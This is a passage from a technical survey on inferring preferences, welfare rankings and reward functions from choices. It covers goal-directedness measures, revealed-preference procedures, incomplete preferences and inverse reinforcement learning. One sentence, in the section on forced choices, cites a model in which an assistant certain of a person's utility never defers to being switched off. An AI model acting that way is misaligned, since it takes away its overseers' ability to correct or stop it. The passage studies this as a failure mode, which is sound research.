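One is to widen what counts as behaviour. She models some agents as having a computer, so that starting a calculation is an action and its result is an observation. The policy then includes what the agent chooses to calculate, and she describes it as reflecting the agent's "conscious thoughts". If the robot's planner works out its route on such a computer, its policy in this wider sense differs from the lookup table's. Similarly, seeing a chess player start to analyse an attack and then abandon it would give an observer evidence that the moves alone do not contain.

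The observer then has to decide which physical events count as calculations. With a loose enough interpretation, the observer could find any calculation in any sufficiently complicated object, so Kosoy requires that the calculations actually take place. Under her counterfactual test, a program is running somewhere if the world would look different had the program given a different result. For example, suppose something in the world would have been different if a standard test for prime numbers had reported that a certain huge prime was not prime. Then someone or something has run that test.

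The program is also useful for finding the agent. To infer a person's preferences, an observer has to decide what counts as the person's inputs and outputs. These could be light on the retina and muscle movements, or signals at the edge of the brain, and the person's inner monologue may or may not be an output. The observer also needs to know what the person would do in situations that never arise. Kosoy proposes searching for the programs that the world is running and using ADAM to decide which of them are agents. A program determines what an agent would do in every situation, so finding the right one would supply the complete policy that theorems about inference usually assume. She calls the plan informal, and nobody has shown how to carry it out for a human brain.

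### Measuring goal-directedness by prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Its method measures the degree to which a system pursues a goal. The method in *Discovering Agents* only determines whether something is an agent and, unlike this one, needs the observer to mark certain variables in advance.

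Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, compares two predictions of the system's behaviour. One assumes that it follows a Boltzmann policy for some utility function, with whatever value of β predicts best. The other assumes that it chooses at random. For a single decision with n options, MEG is the average of

log(probability under the Boltzmann policy) − log(1/n).

In their example, a mouse can go left or right to look for cheese, and can smell which side the cheese is on. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting Boltzmann policy also gives that move a probability of 80%. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Subtracting ln ½, which is −0.69, gives the mouse a score of 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

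Kosoy's measure penalises a reward contrived to fit exactly the observed policy, because such a reward is complicated. In MEG, MacDermott and colleagues instead let the observer choose which variables the goal can be about, and they exclude the agent's own actions. If actions were included, every agent that never acts at random would get the maximum score. For the same reason, they say, measuring how strongly a language model pursues goals about the text it writes would tell us little. MEG avoids the difficulties of measuring complexity, but an observer who leaves out the variables the agent cares about may conclude that the agent has no goal.

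MEG also gives a goal and its opposite the same score, because β can be negative. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues intend this, because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They suggest that anyone who disagrees could make the score negative for policies that do worse than random. That change would introduce the same assumption about competence as Kosoy's measure.

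A high score also doesn't show what an agent wants for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a target only through some intermediate variables, it scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. As they put it, an agent with goals for next week must also have goals for tomorrow. Similarly, if the cheese appears only when the mouse presses a lever, the mouse will score at least as high for the lever as for the cheese, even if it presses the lever only to get the cheese.

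One of their experiments shows how the best-scoring goal can be too narrow. A simulated agent had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the area that counted as the goal, the agent's score for its true reward fell, because more policies did well by chance. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the area and so seemed to want only that part. Kosoy's measure can also favor a goal that is too narrow. If 1 in 2¹⁰ random policies reaches the area and 1 in 2¹³ reaches the nearest part, the narrower goal scores three points more, minus the extra bits needed to describe it.

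MEG evaluates behaviour only in the situations the agent encounters. Two nearly identical policies can therefore have very different scores if their first steps lead to different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that understanding the algorithm inside a neural network could help with this problem and with finding out which variables a goal is about.

### One program with different goals

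Suppose an observer has the complete program with every part correctly labelled, and the part labelled "preferences" is a rule to maximise the number of coins in "my account". Two copies of the program run on different computers, and each has its own account. The copies have the same code and would respond identically to the same inputs, but copy A prefers a world in which it has ten coins and copy B has none, while copy B prefers the reverse.

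The copies have the same goal, that "I" should have coins, if the options are "I have ten coins" and "I have none". Kosoy describes identical copies of an agent this way, as having one utility function over their own actions and observations, even when they play against each other. But ranking worlds also requires knowing which copy "I" refers to, and the code doesn't contain that information. The inferred preference therefore again depends on how the observer describes the options.

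Programs that learn from a reward signal are a simple example, since each copy pursues its own signal. But two copies of a program that wants as many trees as possible, wherever they grow, agree about which worlds are better, so the argument doesn't apply to them. An observer can tell the two kinds of goal apart by offering copy A a choice between one coin or tree for itself and two for copy B. A will take the one coin if it wants coins for itself, but will choose the two trees near B if it wants trees anywhere.

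An assistant that adopts the rule about "my account" word for word will fill its own account instead of the agent's. To act for copy A, it has to replace "my" with "copy A's", which requires knowing where the program is running as well as what it contains.

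## A single ranking as the output

Besides collecting evidence, an observer must decide what form the answer will take. The most demanding form is a single complete ranking for each possible body of data. No ranking fits the friend's two choices, so a procedure that has to rank x and y will contradict at least one of them. Six rankings fit an agent that takes a from {a, b} and c from {c, d}, so the procedure needs a criterion besides the data to select one. Economists have mostly worked on data that no ranking fits, and reward-learning researchers on data that many rankings fit.

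### Adding up choices

Chambers and Hayashi call a procedure of this kind an *individual welfare functional*. It takes in p(x|θ), the share of occasions on which the agent chooses x in situation θ, and returns a ranking, possibly with ties. They don't try to define welfare. Instead they ask how the rankings for different bodies of data should be related, and impose three axioms:

- *Combination*: if the procedure ranks x at least as high as y for each of two bodies of data, it does the same for any mixture of them. If it ranks x strictly higher for either one, it ranks x strictly higher for the mixture.
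- *Diversity*: for any four options in any order, some body of data makes the procedure rank them strictly in that order.
- *Continuity*: if the procedure ranks x at least as high as y for bodies of data that come closer and closer to some limit, it also does so at the limit.

To illustrate combination, suppose a person chooses one way on cloudy days and another on sunny days, and the procedure puts x above y in both cases. An economist who doesn't know the weather should then put x above y too. Chambers and Hayashi concede that pooling the data this way may lose something important.

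They prove that, with at least four options, a procedure satisfies the three axioms if and only if it ranks options by a score of the form

score of x = Σ uₓ(θ, b)·p(b|θ),

where the sum runs over every situation θ and every option b available in it. The weights uₓ(θ, b) must also meet a technical condition that makes diversity possible.

The proof is easiest to picture if each body of data is a point in space. By combination, if x ranks at least as high as y at two points, it does so everywhere on the straight line between them. The same is true of the points where y ranks at least as high as x. Two such regions can fill the whole space only if they meet at a flat boundary, where a weighted sum equals a constant. Transitivity and diversity then ensure that the boundaries for different pairs of options are consistent with each other, so that each option gets one score.

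This form still allows odd results. How often someone takes tea over coffee could affect the score of a bicycle. Chambers and Hayashi exclude this by requiring that the ranking of x and y depend only on how often the agent chooses each of them, and that choosing x more often count in its favour. They also require that two options the agent never chooses be tied. If every menu has at least four options, the score becomes

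score of x = Σ uₓ(θ)·p(x|θ),

where the sum covers only the situations in which x is available and every weight is positive. Menus of two or three options need further axioms. On the menu {x, y}, for instance, the share of x determines the share of y, so nobody can change one while holding the other fixed.

### Where the weights come from

The axioms don't determine the weights, which Chambers and Hayashi describe as the observer's "prior view" of how much a choice from a particular menu matters. If the procedure must also ignore the names of the options, the weights can depend only on the size of the menu.

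The theorems require four options, but the scoring rule can be applied to the friend's three. Let a choice from {x, y} have weight 1 and a choice from {x, y, z} have weight w. The friend always takes x from the pair and y from the three, so x scores 1, y scores w and z scores 0. x ranks above y exactly when w is below 1. An observer who gives more weight to direct comparisons will buy x, and one who gives more weight to choices from a larger selection will buy y.

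The data still affect the ranking when the choices are less clear-cut. Suppose the friend takes x over y 70% of the time when only those two are offered, and takes x 30%, y 60% and z 10% when all three are. Then x scores 0.7 + 0.3w and y scores 0.3 + 0.6w, so x ranks above y as long as w is below 4/3.

No single value of w gives the right ranking for everyone. Erna likes apples but takes the apple only when there is also an orange, so an observer needs w above 1 to rank the apple above nothing. The visitor who stays for tea, but leaves when the host offers tea or cocaine, makes choices with the same pattern, yet the observer needs w below 1 to conclude that this visitor prefers tea to going home. Whoever chooses w has to know already that manners keep Erna from taking the last apple and that the offer of cocaine puts the visitor off staying.

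If an agent has a strict ranking, always takes the best option and faces every menu, the scores reproduce its ranking whatever the weights. When some menus are missing, the scores can give a different ranking. Suppose an agent with the ranking v ≻ x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ t takes v from {v, x}, x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and y from {y, t}, and every choice has weight 1. Then y scores 2 and x scores 1, although every ranking that fits the data puts x above y. Chambers and Hayashi suggest dividing by the number of situations in which an option appears, but here y still scores higher, with two thirds to x's one half.

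The procedure also ignores the order in which choices occur. Someone who takes x five times and then y five times has probably learned to prefer y, but the two options get the same score. And under diversity, a person's choices can produce any ranking, so an addict who keeps taking a harmful drug will seem better off with it. Chambers and Hayashi mention both problems as topics for later work.

In the published version (2012), Chambers and Hayashi say their main idea is that any way of inferring a person's welfare from choices is subjective and depends on the economist. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) extend this to the rest of the field. They argue that welfare economists have no agreed way to infer welfare from inconsistent choices, and that each proposal rests on its supporters' values, such as the view that consumers' own choices should decide what is good for them.

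### The ranking with the fewest swaps

Another approach is to return the ranking that comes closest to fitting. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, measure closeness in swaps. If an agent chooses a from menu A, the number of swaps a ranking P needs is the number of options in A that P places above a. Let f(A, a) be the share of all observations in which the agent faces A and chooses a. The procedure returns the ranking P that minimises

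Σ f(A, a) × (the number of options in A that P places above a).

For the friend's choices, the six strict rankings need these swaps:

| Ranking | x from {x, y} | y from {x, y, z} |
|---|---|---|
| x ≻ y ≻ z | 0 | 1 |
| x ≻ z ≻ y | 0 | 2 |
| y ≻ x ≻ z | 1 | 0 |
| y ≻ z ≻ x | 1 | 0 |
| z ≻ x ≻ y | 0 | 2 |
| z ≻ y ≻ x | 1 | 1 |

If the friend faces the pair more often than the three options, the best ranking is x ≻ y ≻ z. If the friend faces the three options more often, two rankings tie, both with y first, because nothing in the data favours x over z or z over x. The best present could therefore change from x to y if a shop started stocking z every week instead of every month, even if the friend responded to each menu exactly as before. Chambers and Hayashi's scores would not change, because they use only the shares within each situation.

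The swap measure also violates combination. In this example, an agent faces each pair equally often and there are as many cloudy days as sunny ones.

| | Cloudy days | Sunny days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes x from {x, y} | 35% | 55% | 45% |
| Takes x from {x, z} | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Takes y from {y, z} | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Ranking with fewest swaps | x ≻ z ≻ y | z ≻ x ≻ y | z ≻ y ≻ x |

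Option x ranks above y on both sunny and cloudy days, but below y overall. On cloudy days, x ranks above y only because it does well against z, which does well against y. In the overall ranking, the sunny days cancel x's advantage over z.

The measure comes with a guarantee for agents that have a true ranking but make mistakes. Suppose that, for any two options, the agent chooses the better one at least as often as the worse one from the menus containing both, and strictly more often if it ever faces the two alone. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the true ranking then needs as few swaps as any other, and fewer than every other if the agent faces every menu.

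This is because any wrong ranking has two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them saves one swap for every time the agent chose the better of the two from a menu containing both, and adds one for every time it chose the worse. The agent chose the better one at least as often as the worse one, so the total number of swaps can't go up. Repeating this eventually turns the wrong ranking into the true one.

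Boltzmann-rational agents meet the condition, as do agents that sometimes choose the wrong option by accident. The condition fails for the agent whose lopsided impressions make it take the worse option 60% of the time, and the measure would get that agent's preference backwards. The measure can also fail for agents that seldom notice the best option. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest handling such cases by giving some swaps more weight than others, which again requires the observer's judgement. Lu and Netzer extend the measure to purchases under a budget and find that a similar condition holds for only some models of imperfect choice.

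The smallest total is useful in itself because a ranking that needs few swaps deserves more trust. Apesteguia and Ballester calculated it for an earlier experiment in which 128 people aged about 7, 11 or 21 each chose from 11 menus of two goods. Seventy of them needed no swaps. One participant's choices became consistent after removing just two, but those two needed five swaps in total. Another participant's choices became consistent only after removing three, but each of those needed just one swap. The first participant therefore looks more rational than the second if we count inconsistent choices, but less rational if we count swaps.

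Finding the best ranking can take a lot of computing. Ten options have about 3.6 million strict rankings, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The observer can first reduce the data to counts of how often the agent chose y when x was available, one for each ordered pair of options. Apesteguia and Ballester show that the remaining task is equivalent to the *linear ordering problem*, which economists also solve to arrange industries by who supplies whom. This problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case quickly. Exact algorithms work for moderate numbers of options, and faster ones give good approximations. Chambers and Hayashi's scores need only addition and sorting.

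### Choosing one reward function

Usually, too many reward functions fit the evidence. Most algorithms return one chosen by a fairly arbitrary rule, or whichever one the calculation happens to reach. In *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing the reward function according to what the observer will use it for. For each use, they define the error of acting on reward function r when the true one is r′. The *robust choice* is the r whose largest error, over all r′ in the feasible set, is smallest.

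Suppose an observer wants to estimate the rewards of two options, and only (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit the data. The error is the larger of the mistakes on the two options. Returning either (1, 0) or (0, 1) risks an error of 1, while returning the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) guarantees an error of exactly 0.5. The midpoint therefore has the smallest worst-case error, even though the observer knows it is false because it doesn't fit the data.

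No answer can have a worst-case error below 0.5, because the two candidates are 1 apart and the distances from any answer to each of them must add up to at least 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that whenever the error behaves like an ordinary distance, the robust choice can at most halve the worst-case error of picking an arbitrary feasible reward function.

Choosing carefully among the feasible reward functions can help more when error is measured by the loss from bad decisions, which doesn't behave like a distance. Suppose an observer wants to copy an optimal policy. Zero reward everywhere is in the feasible set, but every policy is optimal for it, so an assistant that maximises it might do anything. If the observer picks a reward function for which only the observed policy is optimal, the assistant will follow that policy, which removes the loss. Ng and Russell's preference for wide margins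 has this effect.

The midpoint can lead to poor decisions. If we add a third option worth 0.5 under both candidates, they become (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). Their midpoint makes all three options equal, so an assistant might still pick the first and lose 1 if the second candidate is true. If the observer instead returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), the assistant picks the third option and loses only 0.5 whichever candidate is true. The observer has improved the decision by changing the value of the third option, the only value that was certain.

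Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a driver who is late and does 100 km/h where the limit is 50. The driver may always go fast, or may speed only when late. To predict the speed on an ordinary day with the smallest possible worst error, the observer should say 75, although neither explanation predicts that speed. If each km/h of underestimate is three times as bad as one of overestimate, as it might be for someone designing a crash barrier, the best guess rises to 87.5. An observer with two uses therefore generally needs two reward functions, because the one that minimizes the worst error for one use usually doesn't minimize it for the other.

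A small simulation shows how specialised the result can be. A car drives along a road with balls, squares and triangles, which have true rewards of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. The observer has six pieces of evidence, mostly comparisons, and wants to know how much better it is to keep steering left than to keep steering right. The true difference is 0.39. The reward functions that fit the evidence give differences from −0.62 to 1.02, and the robust choice gives the middle of this range, 0.20.

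This has the right sign, but the evidence did not determine it. The reward function was (0.62, 0.48, 0.02), which wrongly puts squares far above triangles. It would be a bad guide to anything except the comparison it was made for. Lazzati and Metelli point out that in this case the observer can skip the reward function and report the middle of the range.

The later version of the work, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* (2026), builds on this idea by measuring how much the ambiguity reduces performance in the intended use. Under the test of Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity is harmless only if every feasible reward function leads to the same decision. Measuring the loss can show that ambiguity does little harm even when the decisions differ. Suppose one feasible reward function assigns two options the rewards (1, 0) and the other assigns them (0.98,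 1). The two functions recommend different options, but taking the first option loses at most 0.02.

All these choices guard against the worst case. An observer who can assign a probability to each candidate might prefer to minimise the average error instead.

### Advice on every pair

A complete ranking can guide a choice from any set of options. If x is sold out, an observer with the ranking x ≻ y ≻ z knows to buy y instead of z, even though the friend has never chosen between just those two. Chambers and Hayashi give this as a reason for wanting a complete ranking, along with its simplicity and the traditional view that rational preferences are complete and transitive.

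A complete ranking also predicts a choice from every menu, so further choices can test it. The ranking x ≻ y ≻ z predicts that the friend will take y from {y, z}, so taking z would refute that prediction. The same choice can't test a procedure that leaves y and z unranked. But this advantage applies only to rankings that an observer offers as predictions. Chambers and Hayashi's ranking is only a stand-in for welfare, so a failed prediction would not show that it was a bad guide to welfare.

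The main objection is that a ranking hides which comparisons came from the observer. With w = 0.5, the scoring rule gives the friend x ≻ y ≻ z. The friend took y when z was available, which supports y ≻ z. The comparison x ≻ y depends on the weight. The friend never took x or z when both were available, so x ≻ z comes from comparing a choice on one menu with the lack of a choice on another. Someone who receives only the ranking will treat all three comparisons as equally well supported. If they also had the total number of swaps, they could tell that the ranking fits badly, but not which pair to doubt.

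An observer can find the doubtful pairs by repeating the calculation with other weights. The friend's scores put x and y above z for any positive w, but the order of x and y reverses at w = 1. Under the swap measure, the order of x and z can reverse too. Only y ≻ z holds in every case, so an observer who reports only the comparisons that always hold no longer returns a complete ranking.

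## A set of preferences or an incomplete ranking as the output

An observer who reports only what the evidence supports will often return several rankings, or one ranking with gaps. Suppose the observer of the friend's choices reports both x ≻ y ≻ z and y ≻ x ≻ z. The observer may mean that the friend has one of these rankings, but not know which; that the friend prefers both x and y to z but has no settled view about which of the two is better; or only that x and y are both acceptable presents.

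### Three things a set can be

A *candidate set*, such as the identified set, contains several preferences, one of which is true. The right kind of data can shrink the set, and the agent may be able to say which preference is true.

An *incomplete preference* is a feature of the agent. Theorists often write it as a set of rankings or utility functions too, but then all the members together describe the agent. Neither collecting more data nor asking the agent will reduce the set to one member.

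A *permissible set* contains options instead of preferences. It lists what the agent, or someone acting for it, could choose from a given menu without making a mistake.

Suppose a buyer is choosing between x and y as a present for a friend. If the friend has a ranking that the buyer doesn't know, one of the two is the worse present, and it may be worth asking which. If the friend's preference is incomplete and doesn't rank x against y, the buyer can choose either. An observer can also be unsure which incomplete preference an agent has, in which case each preference in the candidate set leaves some pairs of options unranked.

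### Ranking only what the choices never contradict

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes an incomplete ranking for agents whose choices conflict. Option x ranks above y if the agent never chooses y when x is available. The friend never chose z when x or y was available, so both rank above z. The friend chose x over y once and y over x once, so neither ranks above the other.

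This *unambiguous choice* ranking has no cycles if the agent has faced every menu. The agent has to choose something from {a, b, c}, but if a ranked above b, b above c and c above a, it could choose nothing, because it would never take b when a is there, c when b is there, or a when c is there. But the ranking need not be transitive. If the agent takes a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c} and a from {a, b, c}, then a ranks above b and b above c, but a and c are unranked because the agent has taken each when the other was available.

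Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other ranking can order more pairs of options than the unambiguous ranking without placing some option above one that the agent chose when both were available. A ranking that never does this can place x above y only if the agent never chose y when x was available, and in that case the unambiguous ranking also places x above y.

A single choice is therefore enough to make an option defensible. In one of their examples, a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever only one other flavour is on offer, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Buying nothing may be best, since the shopper chose it from the largest selection. The ranking also allows that strawberry is best and that the thirty flavours were overwhelming.

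The observer still has to decide how finely to describe the options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would remain if someone else chose for the agent. A red car is still red if a relative picks it, so the colour is part of the option. But the rudeness of taking the last apple disappears if the host puts it on Erna's plate. By this test the last apple and an apple from a fuller basket are the same option, so Erna's choices do not rank having an apple against having nothing, although an observer who knows about table manners could infer more from them.

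### Stating a model of the errors

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that such a ranking usually gets coarser as the data grow. A new choice can contradict a comparison but can't establish one that earlier choices contradicted. By contrast, more data can only narrow an identified set.

If the friend also takes z from {y, z}, the attention model adds y ≻ x to the y ≻ z it already implied, so y is the best present. The unambiguous ranking no longer compares y with z and keeps only x above z, so both x and y are defensible.

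Rubinstein and Salant assume that the agent has a true ranking and that the observer, who can state a hypothesis about what distorts it, keeps every ranking that could have produced all the behaviour. In their example, someone chooses among a, b and c, which always appear in alphabetical order. On Mondays the choices follow c ≻ a ≻ b, and on Fridays they follow a ≻ c ≻ b. The unambiguous ranking puts a and c above b but does not rank a against c.

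Suppose, though, that this person takes the first option that is good enough, or the best one available if none is, and that the standard varies from day to day. On Mondays the person passes over a and takes c, so a is not good enough and c is better. The person also takes a from {a, b} on Mondays, and since a is not good enough, it must be better than b. The only ranking that fits is c ≻ a ≻ b. The Friday choices also fit this ranking if the standard is lower that day and a meets it.

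The data could have contradicted the hypothesis, as they do a variant in which the person settles for the last option when none is good enough. That variant wrongly predicts that the person chooses b from {a, b} on Mondays.

A model can even contradict a comparison on which all the data agree. Suppose someone reports the ranking c ≻ b ≻ a ≻ d on one occasion and d ≻ b ≻ a ≻ c on another, so both reports put b above a. Suppose also that whenever this person mistakenly reverses two options, they reverse the order of everything in between as well. Then only c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d and d ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c could have produced both reports, and each of these rankings puts a above b.

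Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, also argue for stating a model and examine the problems with doing so. An obvious problem is that several models may fit the data. In that case, Rubinstein and Salant would keep the rankings from every model the data have not refuted, so their procedure can also return a set of rankings.

For Bernheim and Rangel, the procedure treats choices as a guide to welfare in their own right, not as evidence of some deeper objective, so there is no true ranking for a model to recover. Ignoring independent evidence about the error, such as records of what a shopper looked at, seems wasteful. Without such evidence, the unambiguous ranking at least shows which comparisons the agent's choices contradict.

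### Several utilities in place of one

So far the gaps have come from conflicting choices, but an agent's own preference can also have gaps. In 1962 Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for lotteries and showed that there is still a utility function that gives L a higher average than M whenever the agent prefers L to M. A higher average doesn't always mean the agent has a preference, because the function also gives different averages to lotteries the agent can't compare.

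In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that, under suitable versions of the remaining axioms, a set of utility functions can represent the agent's preferences. The agent holds L at least as good as M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an average. If some functions give L a higher average and others give M a higher one, the agent can't compare the two.

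Suppose an agent has two utilities, u₁ and u₂, perhaps for income and free time. Written as (u₁, u₂), option a scores (1, 0), option b scores (0, 1) and option c scores (0.4, 0.4). The agent can't compare any two of these. The sum u₁ + u₂ is a function of Aumann's type, but it gives a and b 1 and c 0.8, so ranking the options by it would wrongly place c below the other two.

The set of utilities isn't unique. If L has a higher expected utility than another lottery under both u₁ and u₂, it also does under any weighted average of them, so adding the averages to the set leaves the preference unchanged. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that the set is unique apart from such additions and changes of scale and zero point.

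### Indecision and indifference

An agent may be willing to take either of two options because it is indifferent between them or because it is undecided. In 2006 Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed how to distinguish these cases using the agent's choices from other menus. They assume the agent is willing to choose any option that nothing else on the menu beats. If the agent is indifferent between two options, anything that beats one must also beat the other, but if it is undecided, a third option may beat only one of them.

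In Schenone's example, a traveller chooses Amsterdam over Brussels but would accept Korea as an alternative to either. If Korea and Brussels were equally good, the traveller would choose Amsterdam over Korea, and if Korea and Amsterdam were equally good, the traveller would choose Korea over Brussels. The traveller does neither, so under Eliaz and Ok's assumption the traveller can't compare Korea with either city. The model also correctly predicts that the traveller will accept either Amsterdam or Korea when all three are available.

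These choices violate the weak axiom, which Eliaz and Ok replace with a weaker condition. Under their condition, an agent must be willing to choose y from a menu if, for *every* option it chooses from that menu, it has chosen y from some menu containing that option. Under the weak axiom, *one* such option is enough. The traveller has accepted Brussels when Korea was available but never when Amsterdam was, so only the weak axiom requires the traveller to accept Brussels when all three are available.

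The traveller may have a complete preference but be bad at noticing small differences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) distinguishes this limit of discernment from true incomparability, which comes from having several utilities. If the traveller noticed only differences greater than 1, and valued Amsterdam at 2, Korea at 1.2 and Brussels at 0.8, the choices would be the same.

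A longer chain of options can rule that explanation out. Suppose the traveller prefers Amsterdam in a better hotel to plain Amsterdam, and plain Amsterdam to Brussels, but would accept Korea as an alternative to any of them. Each strict preference requires a gap of more than 1, so the better hotel and Brussels are more than 2 apart, and Korea can't be within 1 of both.

For all these tests, the observer needs to know every option the agent is willing to take, but most records show only the one it took. If the traveller goes to Korea one year and Amsterdam the next, the observer has to judge whether both were acceptable each time or whether the traveller's tastes changed.

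### Which options are permissible

When an agent has several utilities, there are two common rules for which options it may choose.

- *Maximality*: an option is permissible unless some single rival beats it under every utility.
- *E-admissibility*: an option is permissible if it is at least as good as every rival under at least one utility.

Maximality and E-admissibility can permit different options. Suppose options a, b and c score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) under utilities u₁ and u₂. Neither a nor b beats c under both utilities, so maximality permits c. But if u₁ has weight w and u₂ has weight 1 − w, a scores w and b scores 1 − w, so at least one of them scores 0.5 or more. Option c scores 0.4 at every weight, so it is never best and E-admissibility excludes it.

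This calculation counts every weighted average as one of the agent's utilities. Benavoli and colleagues define a version of the second rule that counts only the utilities on the list. The difference would matter if c scored (0.6, 0.6), because c would then be best under equal weights but not under u₁ or u₂ alone. The preference is the same with or without the averages, so an observer who knows only which pairs the agent can compare has no basis for leaving the averages out.

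Pairwise choices can't show which of the two rules an agent follows. Both rules permit c from {a, c}, where it is best under u₂, and from {b, c}, where it is best under u₁. The rules can be told apart only when the agent chooses from all three options.

The disagreement disappears if the agent can choose by tossing a coin and cares about average utility. A fair coin flip between a and b has an average utility of 0.5 under both utility functions, which is higher than c's utility under either, so maximality excludes c as well.

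### Making people choose

People who compare answers to train a language model usually have to pick one. Benavoli and colleagues argue that forcing a choice can make a rational person look irrational in the training data.

Suppose the person has two utilities and settles conflicts by giving weight w to the first and 1 − w to the second. They mean to use the same weight every time, but in practice w varies a little. If they see the same pair twice, they may give opposite answers. When w has mean t and a small standard deviation τ, the chance that they choose x over y is about

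Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the advantages of x over y under the two utilities and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula has the same form as a standard model of a person with one utility who makes random errors, except that the amount of noise depends on the pair.

For example, let t be 0.5 and τ be 0.1. If x is better by 1 under the first utility and worse by 0.8 under the second, its average advantage is 0.1 and the person chooses it about 71% of the time. If x is better by 0.1 under both, its average advantage is also 0.1, but the person always chooses it. A learner that assumes equal noise for every pair will estimate a far larger advantage in the second case.

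The person in this model never picks an option that is worse under both utilities, so the reversals come from being forced to choose, not from carelessness. Mistaking them for carelessness can affect more than the inferred utilities. In Benavoli and colleagues' model of an assistant that people can switch off, an assistant that is certain of a person's utility and regards the person as error-prone never defers to them.

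One proposal is to let people say they can't compare two options, and to learn several utilities from their answers. In a simulated example with two hidden utilities, a program using this method learned both from 100 choices, up to changes that preserve the order of the options.

However, people might also say "I can't compare these" when two answers are equally good, when the difference is too small to notice, or when they don't want to think about it. A learner that treated all these cases as conflicts between utilities would misinterpret them. Forced choices are also useful because they show roughly what weight a person uses when a decision can't wait, but it is a mistake to interpret variation in that weight as error.

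### Intersecting sets of reward functions

Research on reward functions has concentrated on sets of candidates. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of evidence as a restriction on the true reward function. A demonstration may show that a policy is optimal, or at most some amount t worse than optimal. A comparison shows that one course of behaviour earns at least as much total reward as another. The feasible set contains every reward function that meets all the restrictions, so new evidence can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

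Many of these restrictions are linear inequalities like Ng and Russell's, so an algorithm can represent the set of reward functions by its inequalities instead of listing its members. It can then search the set for the reward function that maximizes or minimizes some quantity.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, apply this approach to several people who all perform a task imperfectly. For each demonstrator k, the observer declares a limit εₖ on how far that person falls short of the best possible behaviour. A reward function r stays in the set if

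(the highest value of r·d for any policy) − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every k.

Here d lists the share of time a policy spends on each action in each state, with later steps discounted, and dₖ is the list for demonstrator k. Rewards are never negative and add up to 1, which fixes their scale.

Suppose there is one state with three actions, a, b and c. The first demonstrator always takes a, and its reward is within 0.2 of the best possible. Rewards of (1, 0, 0) for a, b and c fit this. A second demonstrator always takes b, and its reward is within 0.1 of the best possible. This rules out (1, 0, 0), because b would fall short by 1, but (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) fits both demonstrators.

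Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator always shrinks the set if ε is less than α/n, where α is the share of time the newcomer spends on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator tried, and n is the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators tried. This is because a reward function that gives 1/n for each pair already tried and 0 for every other pair makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, so it was in the set. The newcomer falls short of optimal by α/n under this function, which is more than ε, so the function is no longer in the set.

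The set of reward functions can also come close to the set an optimal demonstrator would have revealed, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. This requires that, for each seriously wrong reward function, some demonstrator falls further short of optimal under it than the declared limit allows, which rules that function out. Demonstrators with different skills can together rule out all the seriously wrong functions even when none could do so alone.

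To test this, the researchers simulated travellers in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each traveller knew only one. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred rewards. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one traveller to 0.043 with all 20. A method that assumes noisy but mostly good behaviour hardly improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gives high rewards to whatever the travellers do often.

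In a second test, five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to score answers, and it scored a correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five.

These results depend on limits that the observer has to supply. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward function, while limits that are too loose leave the set of possible reward functions large. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the result works, but they consider this a stopgap.

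### Choosing from a set that is too large

A reward that is the same for every action satisfies all of Kim and colleagues' inequalities, because every demonstrator is then optimal. This reward does no harm by their measure, since the truly best policy is also optimal under it, but it gives an assistant no guidance. The researchers therefore pick the feasible reward function that gives the demonstrators the largest average advantage over a policy known to be worse. Their experiments test this rule together with the set of feasible rewards, so they can't show how useful the set would be without the rule.

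An incomplete ranking can be uninformative in the same way. If an agent's choices conflict on every pair, the unambiguous ranking rules out no option. Bernheim and Rangel would let an observer discard some choices, such as those made under confusing conditions, but want the reasons stated openly. The problem may be modest in practice. In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2021) tested two approaches that need no model of errors, using standard laboratory and field data. They found that these approaches usually leave little doubt about what to select from each menu.

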